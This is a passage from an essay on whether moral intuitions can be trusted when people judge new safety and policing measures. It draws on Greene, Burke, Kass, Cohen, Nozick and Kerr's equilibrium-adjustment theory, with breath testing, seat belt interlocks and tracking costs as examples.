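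The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues in *Moral heuristics* that people use moral rules of thumb, which generally work but sometimes produce serious mistakes. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) says these mistakes arise when people take rules that suited one range of problems and treat them as universal. This explains how someone with a sound moral sense can still misjudge a new device. It also suggests looking for the ordinary problem that the rule was good for.

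One of Sunstein's rules is to condemn people who knowingly accept that some deaths will occur. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, a commentary on his work, points out that cost-benefit analysis makes indirect deaths visible and so makes the analyst seem callous, even if she is trying to minimize total deaths. An official who publishes a new measure's expected death toll may therefore provoke more moral anger than one who never estimated the toll of the old arrangement.

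Showing that a moral rule of thumb has misfired is harder than showing that someone has made a mistake in arithmetic. Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, admits that clear cases are rare in morals and politics but maintains that we can identify errors without taking a contentious moral view. For instance, people react especially badly when a safety product such as an airbag causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accept that people use moral rules of thumb but think that this aversion to betrayal may be reasonable. If we count only deaths, the aversion looks like a mistake whenever it leads someone to choose the more dangerous product, but it may not be one if being able to trust one's protectors has value of its own.

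In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggest which way intuitions are likely to err. For most of history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only those around them. Persson and Savulescu think that, as a result, we favour people close to us and the near future, respond weakly to large numbers, and feel more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent. If they are right, people will tend to undervalue a measure that saves unidentified strangers but visibly burdens people they know. Nobody can observe how these tendencies evolved, but psychologists can test whether people have them now, and experiments on omission bias give some support to the last one.

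### Random breath testing as a new proposal

Random breath testing allows police to stop drivers and test them for alcohol even if they show no sign of drinking. When governments began to consider it in the 1970s, police in several countries were already testing drivers they suspected of drinking. A driver who heard of the proposal then might have felt at once that police have no business stopping people who have done nothing wrong. Would that reaction have been a quick judgement about an unfamiliar problem?

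Part of the problem is very old. Guards at city gates, customs officers and toll collectors had power over travellers, and some used it to extract bribes or harass outsiders. Many cultures have passed on a wariness of such people, and some drivers will have had their own reasons for it. The wariness may be even older, since a stronger stranger blocking the path was dangerous long before there were officials.

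The testing device was newer. Without one, an officer had to judge drunkenness from a driver's speech, smell and walk. A breath test replaces much of that judgment with a measurement. Stops without suspicion were partly new, because travellers expected them at a border but not on the way home from dinner. The least familiar feature was the way the measure was supposed to prevent harm. A random test can catch a drunk driver, but supporters hoped that it would mainly deter people who might never meet a checkpoint. Personal experience could hardly have taught our driver how large this benefit would be, because people don't see the crashes that deterrence prevents.

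In the objector's experience, a police stop meant that an officer suspected her or wanted something from her. If police stop every car on a road, a stop means neither. Her intuition then relies on a connection that no longer holds, and Greene's argument gives us good reason to discount it. But if officers choose which cars to stop, the connection may still hold, because an officer can pick on people he dislikes, and her intuition draws on long experience of that. A law on "random" testing could permit either practice. Her objection deserves more weight when officers choose the cars, even if she feels equally strongly about both practices.

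### What counts as unfamiliar

Dale doubts that there is a principled way to sort problems into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Greene treats driving as unfamiliar to a learner, but a learner already has relevant abilities from evolution and culture, such as tracking moving objects and reading signs. No problem would be unfamiliar if any relevant ability were enough to make it familiar, and nearly every problem would be unfamiliar if any new detail were enough to make it so, because circumstances almost never repeat exactly. Greene's examples also conflict with each other. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can also teach a child who grows up riding in cars something about driving.

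The most promising definition Dale considers is that an unfamiliar problem combines familiar parts in a new way that demands effortful thought. He objects that Greene has no principled way to say how much effort is enough. Familiarity also varies from person to person. A climate scientist's daughter may have thought about climate change all her life, while her friend has hardly considered it. Greene could tell each person to judge how familiar a problem is to her, but people are poor judges of their own mental processes. Dale concludes that we should abandon the concept of an unfamiliar problem.

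We can trust quick judgements less as relevant experience becomes scarcer, even if we cannot say exactly when a problem becomes unfamiliar. A more serious difficulty is that people differ in their experience, so we cannot dismiss a whole public's reaction at once. A driver who has been stopped by police twenty times knows things about how they use their discretion at the roadside that a driver who has never been stopped does not. If the two disagree about breath tests, the first driver's intuition is better informed, at least about how officers behave.

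Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one for which our experience is inadequate, but Butterfill objects that what counts as adequate depends on how the fast processes work. A person who has never seen a cartoon can probably follow the movements in it, even though cartoons presumably played little part in human evolution. The fast processes that handle moving objects follow general principles, which carry over to the new case. We know much less about the fast processes behind moral judgement, so we can't tell just by looking at a new measure whether they will handle it well. In slides for 2025–26, Butterfill adds that it would be a miracle if our quick judgements were reliable in every kind of unfamiliar case, but not if they were reliable in one kind.

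A strange situation may also consist of ordinary parts. Butterfill's *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* makes this point about the footbridge. Few people have stood above a runaway trolley, but most know what it is to betray someone or to use someone for their own ends. To show that the whole situation is familiar, we would have to identify its key parts, show that each is familiar, and show that combining them adds nothing new. The breath test fails at the second step, because deterring thousands of strangers is not part of ordinary experience. But the driver's objection may not depend on that part. If she objects only to an officer's power to choose his targets, only her familiarity with that power matters.

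Butterfill still thinks the principle has practical uses. One comes from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises people to trust an intuition when their past experience is representative of the present case and has come with plenty of valid feedback. This is easier to apply than Greene's definition. Drivers can get some feedback on whether police treat them fairly, so under Hogarth's rule we would listen to them about that. They get almost none on how many deaths a checkpoint prevents, so we would look for figures instead.

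The other use relies on disagreement. Greene argues that if two people accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of them has misleading intuitions, and until they can tell which, "both parties should distrust their intuitions". Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too. Two people might also disagree about breath tests only because one expects the tests to work and the other doesn't, in which case their disagreement wouldn't be evidence about their moral intuitions.

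### Greene's later account of moral learning

The philosopher Peter Railton argued that Greene underestimated intuitions, because emotional learning can be flexible and sensitive to a great deal of evidence. Railton imagines a defence lawyer who senses that her careful, detached style is failing with a jury and wins the case by speaking from the heart. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) accepts much of this argument and gives a fuller account of how intuitions go wrong. He now thinks that the reactions he once partly attributed to an innate, specialized response come mainly from learning within a person's lifetime. But he argues that even a sophisticated learner needs good data, meaning a representative set of cases, and good training, meaning feedback that matches the learner's values.

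Greene's main illustration is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters take the rat out, feed it until it is full, and put it back. Under some conditions it keeps pressing the lever. The rat has attached a value to pressing the lever itself, so it still wants to press when the food has become worthless to it. An animal that kept track of which action leads to which result could stop as soon as it lost interest in food. Greene, following the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, thinks many human intuitions resemble the rat's habit and do badly when an action no longer has the consequences it had when we learned how to feel about it.

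The driver who feels accused at a checkpoint where police stop every car is in a similar position. Her feeling about police stops formed at a time when officers singled people out. Intuitions can also be badly trained. In some communities, people earn approval by distrusting the police, and in others by supporting them. Members of either can acquire confident intuitions about breath tests without learning anything about the tests. Greene thinks intuitions do fairly well on everyday conflicts between selfishness and cooperation within a group, and much worse on controversies that divide groups with different values.

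This version partly answers Dale and Butterfill, because we no longer have to classify a whole problem as familiar or unfamiliar. We can instead ask which cases someone learned from, and who or what rewarded her for reacting as she did. Those questions are still hard, but historians and psychologists can investigate them.

### From psychology to ethics

Even a complete account of where an objection came from might not tell us whether it is right. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) challenges Greene's earlier work, but the challenge applies to any argument of this kind. Berker argues that the step from brain science to ethics is either a bad inference or relies on a moral intuition about which features of a case matter, which makes the brain science irrelevant. In one of Greene's own examples, if research finds that juries in death penalty cases respond to race, we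 conclude that they sometimes decide badly. But we can conclude this only because we already believe that race shouldn't affect the verdict.

The No Cognitive Miracles Principle avoids part of this challenge because it is about how people acquire skills, not which features matter morally. But it depends on moral judgement resembling other skills, and Dale notes that people who judge facts about the world reliably may not judge moral questions reliably. A learner who hits a wall has plainly driven badly, but a bad moral judgement produces no such obvious sign of error. In a later account, Greene measures success by the values we already hold, which helps only where people share those values.

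Lott argues that psychological findings about our inclination to accept a moral principle make no difference to whether it is justified. If we can identify a value that supports the principle, we should keep it whatever psychologists discover, and if we can't, we should probably give it up anyway. Lott's example is the doctrine that deliberately using harm to achieve an end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. Greene says that this doctrine merely summarizes our intuitions. Lott replies that the philosopher Warren Quinn gave a rationale for it, which is that people who use others in this way treat them as material for their own plans and not as equals.

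We could treat the objection to random stops in the same way. Someone might argue that requiring suspicion before a stop protects people from harassment, or that free people shouldn't have to prove their innocence to an official. The driver's evolutionary history has no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

Lott's dilemma is convincing when someone has offered an argument, but less so when we have only an intuition, which is common when a measure is new. We need to know whether a witness is honest if we have only her word, and we similarly need to know whether an intuition is reliable if no argument supports it. Many philosophers think a strong intuition can justify a belief to some degree even if nobody can yet explain the intuition. For anyone who agrees with them, it matters a great deal whether the intuition comes from relevant experience.

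### Whether supporters' intuitions are any better

The feeling that a new measure is obviously worthwhile is also a quick judgement. Someone who has just read about a fatal crash may be certain that police should test every driver, but that certainty is no more based on experience of random testing than the objector's is. On Greene's view of disagreement, both should distrust their first reactions.

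The trolley cases raise a similar problem. Most people agree that it should make no moral difference whether we kill with our hands or with a switch, but we can't infer from this which reaction to correct. Greene himself asks whether we are too sensitive to pushing someone or not sensitive enough to flipping a switch. With breath tests, we may be overreacting to the officer at the car window, or we may be failing to notice a small imposition on a million drivers because each loses only a few minutes. Persson and Savulescu's account allows for both mistakes. A mind that evolved in small groups could underestimate both the benefits of a measure that works on a large scale and the danger of giving officials power on that scale.

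Sometimes supporters have calculated a measure's benefits while their opponents have only a feeling, and then step five favours the supporters. But nobody could calculate the effect of random breath testing before some government had tried it. Supporters had to guess how many drivers it would deter, and a guess can come from the same feeling that made the measure attractive. Greene warns that long deliberation does not prevent this, because reasoning that starts from bad intuitions may end in a bad conclusion or in a compromise between good and bad ones. His argument therefore supports a trial with careful measurement more than adoption or rejection when a measure is easy to reverse.

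An unreliable objection does not count in a measure's favour either. If people are as likely to object to a good measure as to a bad one (a likelihood ratio of one), their objection does not change the odds that the measure is good. The same is true of uninformed enthusiasm.

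## The case for trusting inherited norms and rights

Greene says culture is one of the ways trial and error can train an intuition. Defenders of tradition think culture carries much more than he allows, including knowledge nobody can put into words. Some philosophers also defend existing arrangements, or the rights people claim against new ones, for reasons that don't depend on tested experience.

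### Customs as stored knowledge

The Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke made the classic case while attacking the French revolutionaries, who wanted to rebuild their country's institutions from abstract principles. He argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He defended "prejudice", meaning a judgement people hold before they have thought about it, which is close to a moral intuition. He thought people should keep a prejudice even after working out the reason behind it, because it moves them to act and is ready when an emergency leaves no time to deliberate.

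In *The Thing* (1929), the English essayist G. K. Chesterton turned a similar thought into a rule for reformers. He imagines a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what the fence is for, and says he may then be allowed to remove it. Chesterton asks for less deference than Burke does, because he sets a task that a reformer can finish.

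The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to explain how a custom could contain knowledge that no single person ever had. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts an economic planner would need are scattered among millions of people, and that prices let those people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. In a related account, he later argued that groups with better rules of conduct grow or attract imitators, so useful rules spread even if nobody who follows them can say why they work.

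Hayek's process depends on societies trying different rules and living with the results. No society before the 1970s had tried cars that would not start for an unbelted driver, so no custom could have survived by dealing well with them. Chesterton's rule has a similar gap. He argued that somebody must have had a reason for building a fence, since fences do not grow by themselves. But older cars started for unbelted drivers because nobody had fitted them with a sensor, so the regulators at NHTSA had no builder's reasons to look up.

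The best reply is that the inherited norm is about power over people rather than sensors. Governments have employed tax collectors, informers and inspectors for thousands of years, so their subjects have had many chances to learn what officials do when nobody can make them give reasons. Burke warned that power "will survive the shock in which manners and opinions perish". He predicted that once the customs restraining French rulers lost their hold, rulers would turn to preventive killing and confiscation, and the Terror began within three years.

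This reply is stronger against some measures than others. Number-plate cameras let police record where cars have been, and drivers don't need experience with the cameras to know what officials have done with lists of people's movements. The seat belt interlock recorded nothing, involved no roadside officers, and gave officials no power over individual drivers. Distrust of power could still count against NHTSA's authority to write such rules.

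Even where the norm is old enough, survival is an imperfect test. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that prospered. Hayek's process favours rules that help a group grow, and such rules can be terrible for some of the people who live under them. Burke wrote approvingly that thinkers who look for the hidden wisdom in a common prejudice "seldom fail" to find it. This weakens his case, because if a clever person can find wisdom in almost any old belief, finding some is little evidence that the belief is sound.

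Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), extends the defence to status quo bias itself, proposing that such innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true of caution in general, but a habit of resisting every change could be useful on average without helping us tell bad changes from good ones.

Tradition also includes safety measures. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, ordered travellers from plague areas to wait in isolation. Quarantine is therefore a custom more than six hundred years old, which weakens objections to it that appeal to custom. Burke counted restraints, as well as liberties, among people's rights. He thought that both vary with circumstances and that no abstract rule can settle them, so his view does not support an absolute right to be left alone.

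Burke's advice on how to proceed is more useful. He called government an experimental science that cannot be learned from short experience, because the effects of moral causes can take a long time to appear. Greene's argument also supported trying a measure before judging it. Burke's point is a reason for a longer trial than the single year the interlock lasted, particularly if the feared harm is a slow change in how officials behave.

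### Strong reactions as evidence

*Don't Mind the Gap* points out that some opponents of human enhancement connect their trust in intuition and emotion to the tradition of Burke. The best-known argument of this kind is about cloning. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, responded with an essay that he expanded the following year. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued for a ban on cloning people.

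Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. Most people can't, and we do not think less of their horror because of it. He concludes that widespread horror is *prima facie* evidence of a violation, and that those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition bear the entire burden of argument.

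The claim about the burden of argument is much stronger than the claim about evidence. Suppose again that 30% of new measures are bad. Widespread repugnance alone would then make a measure more likely to be bad than good only if it were more than 2.3 times as common against bad measures as against good ones. We can't determine whether it is from Kass's examples, because he chose practices that almost everyone already condemns. To estimate the ratio, we also need to know how often people have been revolted by something harmless.

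People have quite often been revolted by practices that many people now accept. Many white Americans once felt this way about marriage between black and white people. When Edward Jenner's vaccine was new, some critics were disgusted by the idea of putting matter from a diseased cow into a human body, and in 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew small cows bursting out of patients' skin. Kass himself argued in 1972 that new ways of making babies without sex would undermine monogamous marriage. Millions of families have since had children by in vitro fertilization (IVF). Kass would not accept all such cases as false alarms, because he thinks people have sometimes been wrong to lose their repugnance. To count the cases, then, we need a way to judge the practices that does not depend on how people felt about them, at first or later.

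In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust goes wrong because it is a fear of contamination, rooted in discomfort with our own animal bodies and mortality. People ease this discomfort by treating some other group as dirty, and Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes have all suffered as a result. Nussbaum considers indignation a much better basis for law because it involves the thought that someone has done wrongful harm, and other people can check whether that thought is true.

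Her contrast helps many objectors to safety measures. The people who wrote to NHTSA in 1973 were mostly annoyed or indignant. They believed the government had wronged them, and we can assess that belief on its merits. Her contrast also weakens Kass's list of examples, which includes rape and murder. Those crimes have victims, so we have ample reason to condemn them whether or not they disgust us.

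Kass tries to show that his reaction rests on more than familiarity. A friend had asked him to imagine that human beings naturally reproduced without sex and that someone had just invented sexual reproduction, promising greater individuality. The friend asked whether Kass would then have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural. Kass answers that human life could not have arisen without sex, because only sexual animals look outward for a partner, and he thinks that love and social life grew from this. He sidesteps the thought experiment by calling it impossible, but he also gives a reason for valuing sexual reproduction that doesn't depend on our being used to it, which someone who fails the reversal test cannot give.

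Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* (2009), take a position between that of Kass and that of Singer, who wanted to set intuitions aside. They think that intuitions generally serve us well in the right circumstances, but that we should be suspicious of an intuition if it leads to obviously false or inconsistent judgements, conflicts with our more basic beliefs, or is hard to defend. They also cite a warning from the conservative philosopher John Kekes that intuitions are less reliable outside everyday moral situations. They conclude that there is wisdom in "reflecting on repugnance".

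They also describe how a vivid story can distort a forecast. People judge an outcome more likely if an example of it comes easily to mind. Most people who think about human enhancement can easily recall *Brave New World*, but few have a picture of a future in which enhanced and unenhanced people live together peacefully. The phrase "Big Brother" probably distorted forecasts about the interlock in the same way. Schlafly's readers could picture Orwell's police state at once, but they had no ready picture of a country much like their own with fewer road deaths.

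Kass could fairly object to one of these warning signs. He argues that some wisdom resists being put into words, so treating an intuition as suspect because it is inarticulate assumes that he is wrong. Requiring people to give reasons may also do harm. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, the conservative writer Yuval Levin observes that people rarely explain the reasons for a taboo. Roache and Clarke quote his worry that a taboo slowly ceases to exist once people debate its pros and cons. Levin nevertheless concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to join the debate.

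In practice, people who do not share a feeling have no other way to find out what it is about. In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (2016), McConnell and Kennett similarly allow that repugnance may alert us to a need for caution, but they say it has no authority "to end the conversation".

Roache and Clarke argue that in a liberal society the state needs a compelling reason, usually a significant risk to others, before it stops people from doing what they want. Since Kass wants a ban, they think he has to make the case for it. But by the same reasoning, supporters of a compulsory safety measure usually have to make the case for it, because it restricts people too. Supporters can often do so when the measure protects others, as drink-driving laws do, but less easily when it protects only the user.

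### Preferring valuable things that already exist

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, thinks that we should be inclined to keep something valuable even if we could exchange it for something more valuable. His defense of existing things does not depend on their containing any hidden knowledge. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate his view with an example. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used the rare material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should have left *David* alone, because someone who would make the exchange cares only about the statue's beauty and not about the statue itself.

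Cohen also recognizes personal value, such as the value a wedding dress has for the woman who wore it, and thinks we should accept some things as given without trying to control them. None of this is absolute, so we may accept a replacement if it is good enough, though we should still regret what we have lost.

Pugh and colleagues suspect that a thing's history matters more here than its mere existence. In a second version of their story, Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and thinks of a better statue, but he would have to destroy *Eve* to make it. Most of us would mind losing *Eve* less than losing *David*, which people have admired for centuries. If that is right, we have only a weak reason to preserve an arrangement that is a few years old, even if it is valuable.

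A safety rule can threaten something of this kind. Suppose a fire regulation required the owners of a seventeenth-century theatre to tear out its wooden interior. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to look for another way to protect the audience, such as sprinklers, and to accept some extra expense. The ability to drive off without a seat belt is much harder to see as something people should cherish in the same way.

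Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, shows that the principle has odd results if we treat existence as adding value. On this reading, we should replace an existing thing only if:

value of the replacement − value of the existing thing > extra value the existing thing has because it exists

Suppose an existing thing is worth 10 and its existence adds 3. A replacement worth 12 is then not good enough, but one worth 14 is. If someone mistakenly brings in the replacement worth 12, it gains the extra 3 because it now exists. It counts for 15, so we should no longer exchange it for the one worth 14. The principle therefore protects the mistaken replacement against a better one. Bader also asks whether, if we should favour good things because they exist, we should be equally keen to get rid of bad ones. Cohen does not say why not.

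Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. He defines the term as any disposition to prefer an outcome because it is the existing one, whether or not the preference is justified. If we reserve the term for unjustified preferences, his conclusion is that some preferences that look like status quo bias are not.

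Nebel first considers the view that all our reasons come from what we want. On that view, he argues, we cannot plausibly call the bias irrational. Better information would often not remove it, and to call it arbitrary we would have to say that nothing about the existing outcome counts in its favour, which is a judgement about what is worth wanting. He then turns to the view that reasons come from features of the outcomes themselves, and argues roughly as follows:

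1. We have a reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value.
2. If so, we have a reason to prefer outcomes in which we preserve them.
3. This reason depends on the things existing. If they did not exist, we would have no such reason.
4. So we can rationally prefer an outcome that we would not prefer if it were not the status quo.

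Nebel uses the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job has reason to regret the exchange no matter how wonderful the new children are. Nebel contrasts this with a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no cost or confusion. Many people would say Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, because nothing of value would be lost.

This gives people who oppose both raising and lowering some quantity a new answer to Bostrom and Ord. Either change might damage an existing way of life that they have reason to preserve. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, since other reasons may outweigh that one. He does not defend Cohen's principle, so readers who reject it can reject his conclusion. He also says the principle does not support a status quo that preserves injustice or harm.

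That last limit matters a great deal for safety measures, because their purpose is to end an existing harm. The people a measure would save are also existing valuable things, if anything is, and some of them would die if the old arrangement were kept. Cohen's principle may therefore support a life-saving measure more strongly than it supports the custom the measure disturbs.

### Rights as side constraints

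Bader suggests that Cohen should have said that existing things have a status we must respect, rather than extra value. Many philosophers hold a view like this about people. Robert Nozick developed it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describing rights as side constraints that we may not violate just to get better results.

Nozick contrasts side constraints with treating respect for rights as a goal. Someone who wanted to minimize the total number of rights violations would violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations. A side constraint forbids this. Nozick argues that people lead separate lives, so when we sacrifice one person for others, the person we use bears the loss and the others get the benefit. No larger being experiences both. He leaves open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe.

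In 2007 the English judge Stephen Sedley proposed including everyone in the country in the national DNA database, which would help police identify offenders and might deter some crimes. Someone who thinks the state must not take a sample from an innocent person without consent can oppose this without predicting that it would fail or showing that the database is already the best possible size.

She still has to explain why the right exists and how far it extends, and apply it consistently. If she accepts compulsory fingerprinting of innocent people, she has to explain why that is different. She must also accept that other people have rights against being harmed. Nozick noted that almost everything we do puts others at some risk, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary life. He thought a community could prohibit some risky activities if it compensated the people it put at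 a disadvantage. For example, a community that stops someone with epilepsy from driving may owe that person some of the cost of other transport. On this view, even a strong believer in rights could accept some safety measures if the people they disadvantage are compensated.

A deeper criticism is that people drew the boundaries of a right under older conditions. Himma's *Privacy Versus Security* (2007) gives an example. Hardly anyone believed in a separate right to privacy before 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article arguing for a right to be let alone. Property rights already provided much of the protection, because someone who could keep others out of his house could stop them from learning what went on inside it. But keeping people out doesn't stop someone who can learn the same things without entering.

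For most of history, the only way to take something from a person's body was to touch it, so a right against being touched also kept information about the body private. Now police can get a person's DNA from a discarded cup. Someone who objects can't show that this is wrong by appealing to where the boundary has always been, and has to explain what the right was for. That explanation could just as easily support extending the right as narrowing it. Courts face the same choice when they adapt legal rights to new tools.

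Himma also argues that privacy must yield to security when the two conflict directly. He agrees that good consequences alone can never justify infringing a right, but he says a weightier right might. Most people think we may use deadly force to save an innocent person from an attacker but not merely to protect property, which suggests some rights outrank others. Likewise, a psychologist should keep a patient's secret if revealing it would prevent only a petty theft, but not if revealing it is necessary to prevent a murder. Himma infers that privacy ranks below the right to life, on which security depends. He adds that the main theories of state legitimacy, including utilitarian and social contract theories, support the same ranking.

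The condition that the conflict be direct can rule out some security measures. Himma accepts the principle behind the USA PATRIOT Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, but doubts that the principle justifies letting police inspect library records. He thinks terrorists are too careful to do their research with borrowed library books, so the inspections would invade readers' privacy without making anyone safer. If he is right, whether a measure is justified in infringing a right depends partly on whether it works.

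Nozick's distinction suggests a further reply. The attacker in Himma's example is himself the threat, and the psychologist's patient presumably is too, but almost everyone in a universal DNA database is innocent. A person's right to life is ordinarily a right not to be killed, and it does not obviously include a right to have the state take DNA samples from millions of harmless strangers to make her safer. Himma's examples therefore cannot justify a measure that burdens everyone without a further argument that innocent people must bear some burdens for one another's protection. Many people accept that for taxes and airport security queues, where the burden on each person is small.

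## The view that old limits protected values worth restoring

In 1950, an American who walked across town could be fairly sure that nobody was recording where she went. She had no legal right to this. Police were free to follow anybody in public, but doing so discreetly took several officers, and few people were worth the expense. If her granddaughter objects that a network of street cameras violates her right not to be followed, she is mistaken about the law, but she has lost privacy that her grandmother had in practice.

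Several legal scholars think many people who object to new technology notice a real loss but misdescribe what is wrong. If so, even when an objector's argument fails, we should find out what the old limit protected and decide whether the law ought to protect it now.

### When cost did the work of a right

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Surden (2007) begins by observing that prices, social norms and physical obstacles restrain people as well as law does, each by making some behaviour more expensive, unpleasant or difficult. Some obstacles, such as fences, are deliberate. Others are what Surden calls latent structural constraints, physical or cost barriers that protect an interest although nobody designed them to. For example, we expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because passers-by can't see through it, so no legislature has needed to ban looking into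 closed bags from across the street.

Surden compares this protection with a legal right. Under a standard definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, a person has a right against interference if other people have a duty not to interfere. A technical barrier imposes no duty, but it also makes other people refrain, so the person it protects may be just as well off. But a technical barrier can vanish when somebody starts selling a device that overcomes it, while a legal right usually lasts until a court or legislature changes it.

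Surden wants lawmakers to look for such interests before the new device becomes common, and to ask whether each one deserves legal protection. He doesn't assume that they all do. Technical barriers block useful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. Before scanners, a closed bag kept its contents private, but it also kept guards from quickly checking for a bomb. A law, by contrast, can allow scanners at airports and forbid them on the street.

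Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani measured one such barrier, the cost of following a suspect, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They estimated that secretly following a suspect with five officers in five cars cost $275 an hour. A GPS tracker on the suspect's car cost about $10 an hour over one day and 36 cents an hour over 28 days, because nearly all the expense came at the start. Tracking a phone through its network cost from $5.21 an hour for one day with an expensive carrier down to 4 cents an hour for 28 days with a cheap one.

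Over 28 days, the cars cost about $185,000, the GPS tracker about $240 and the cheapest phone tracking roughly $30. With a million dollars, a police force could follow five people for four weeks by car, about 4,000 by GPS, or more than 30,000 by phone. A force that can afford only five targets will probably choose people it has good reason to suspect, so the expense had part of the effect of a legal rule requiring suspicion. Cheaper tracking weakens that effect because a force that can afford to follow 30,000 people doesn't have to choose so carefully.

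Bankston and Soltani suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a new method of tracking threatens privacy people could reasonably expect if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. This lets us check an objection without relying on how strongly anyone feels. If a measure makes some kind of surveillance hundreds of times cheaper, someone who says she has lost something is probably right. But the rule doesn't show whether the loss matters. DNA testing made it far easier to identify a rapist from traces he left behind, and few people think the old difficulty protected anything worth keeping.

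### Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment

Surden addresses lawmakers. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that American judges have been restoring lost protections for generations, often by instinct. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". If something the police do counts as a search, they generally need a warrant, and a magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause, roughly a fair probability of finding evidence. The detailed rules look arbitrary. Police need a warrant to measure the heat of a house's walls but not to photograph the house from a plane, and they need one to search a home but not a car. Kerr thinks most of these rules make sense as a series of corrections:

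1. Imagine a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers may watch people in public and question them, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and normally a warrant to search a home. These rules give the police a certain amount of power.
2. A new tool or practice changes how much power the same rules give. A flashlight lets officers see into dark places. A telephone lets conspirators plan a crime without travelling to a meeting that an officer might notice.
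3. If the change is small, judges leave the rules alone.
4. If it greatly strengthens the police, judges tighten the rules. If it greatly weakens them, judges loosen the rules.
5. In both cases they are trying to return police power to about its earlier level.

Kerr compares the judges to drivers who press the accelerator going uphill and ease off going down, so as to keep a constant speed.

Cars are his best example of loosening. Before cars, smugglers had to carry contraband in a sack or a wagon, where officers had a fair chance of seeing it. By the end of the 1920s, about 80% of American families owned a car, and bootleggers could move liquor quickly and out of sight. Government lawyers told the Supreme Court that the car had disturbed "a proper balance" between public authority and personal liberty. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed officers with probable cause to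 search a car without a warrant. Chief Justice Taft's opinion relied on old rules about searching ships, but in a private letter he had called the car the greatest instrument for escaping punishment in many years and complained that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect".

Kerr admits that nobody knows exactly what limits applied to searches of carriages, so we can't say how closely the new rule matched the old balance. The rule also remains in force even though Prohibition, the emergency that produced it, ended in 1933. Officers with probable cause can still break open a locked trunk without a warrant, or search the belongings of passengers they don't suspect of anything.

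Anyone who cites the old balance against a new police tool should therefore also consider restoring that balance when technology has made policing harder. For example, if she wants stricter rules because tracking has become cheap, she should consider looser ones when encryption hides messages that officers could once have read with a warrant. If she accepts only the adjustments that favour privacy, her argument must rest on something other than the old balance.

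Kerr doesn't claim that judges always try to restore the balance or always succeed. In cases about administrative searches, such as building inspections, the Court weighs the current interests on each side. His theory is therefore a better guide to tools for catching offenders than to many other safety measures.

### From thermal imagers to phone records

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the latest in a line of decisions about tools that let police learn more with less effort. In an earlier one, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street and found part of the garage unusually hot. The heat came from lamps the owner was using to grow marijuana, and the reading helped the agents get a warrant. Without the imager, they would have had to go inside to measure the heat. Justice Scalia held that using the device was a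 search, and that the Court should preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

Scalia's rule covers technology "not in general public use". That condition is awkward for anyone who wants to keep an old balance, because the protection could shrink as thermal cameras become common. Four justices dissented, but Kerr points out that they shared the majority's concern about new technology and disagreed only because they thought this crude device had not yet changed much.

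The Court's first decisions about tracking concerned radio beepers. In 1983 it let police use one to help follow a car on public roads, since officers could have followed the car by eye. It left open the question of round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. A year later, it held that police needed a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a private home. The two rulings left the police with about the same powers as before. Bankston and Soltani's estimates fit this result. Officers had to stay within range of a beeper, so using one still cost over $100 an hour, well short of a tenfold saving.

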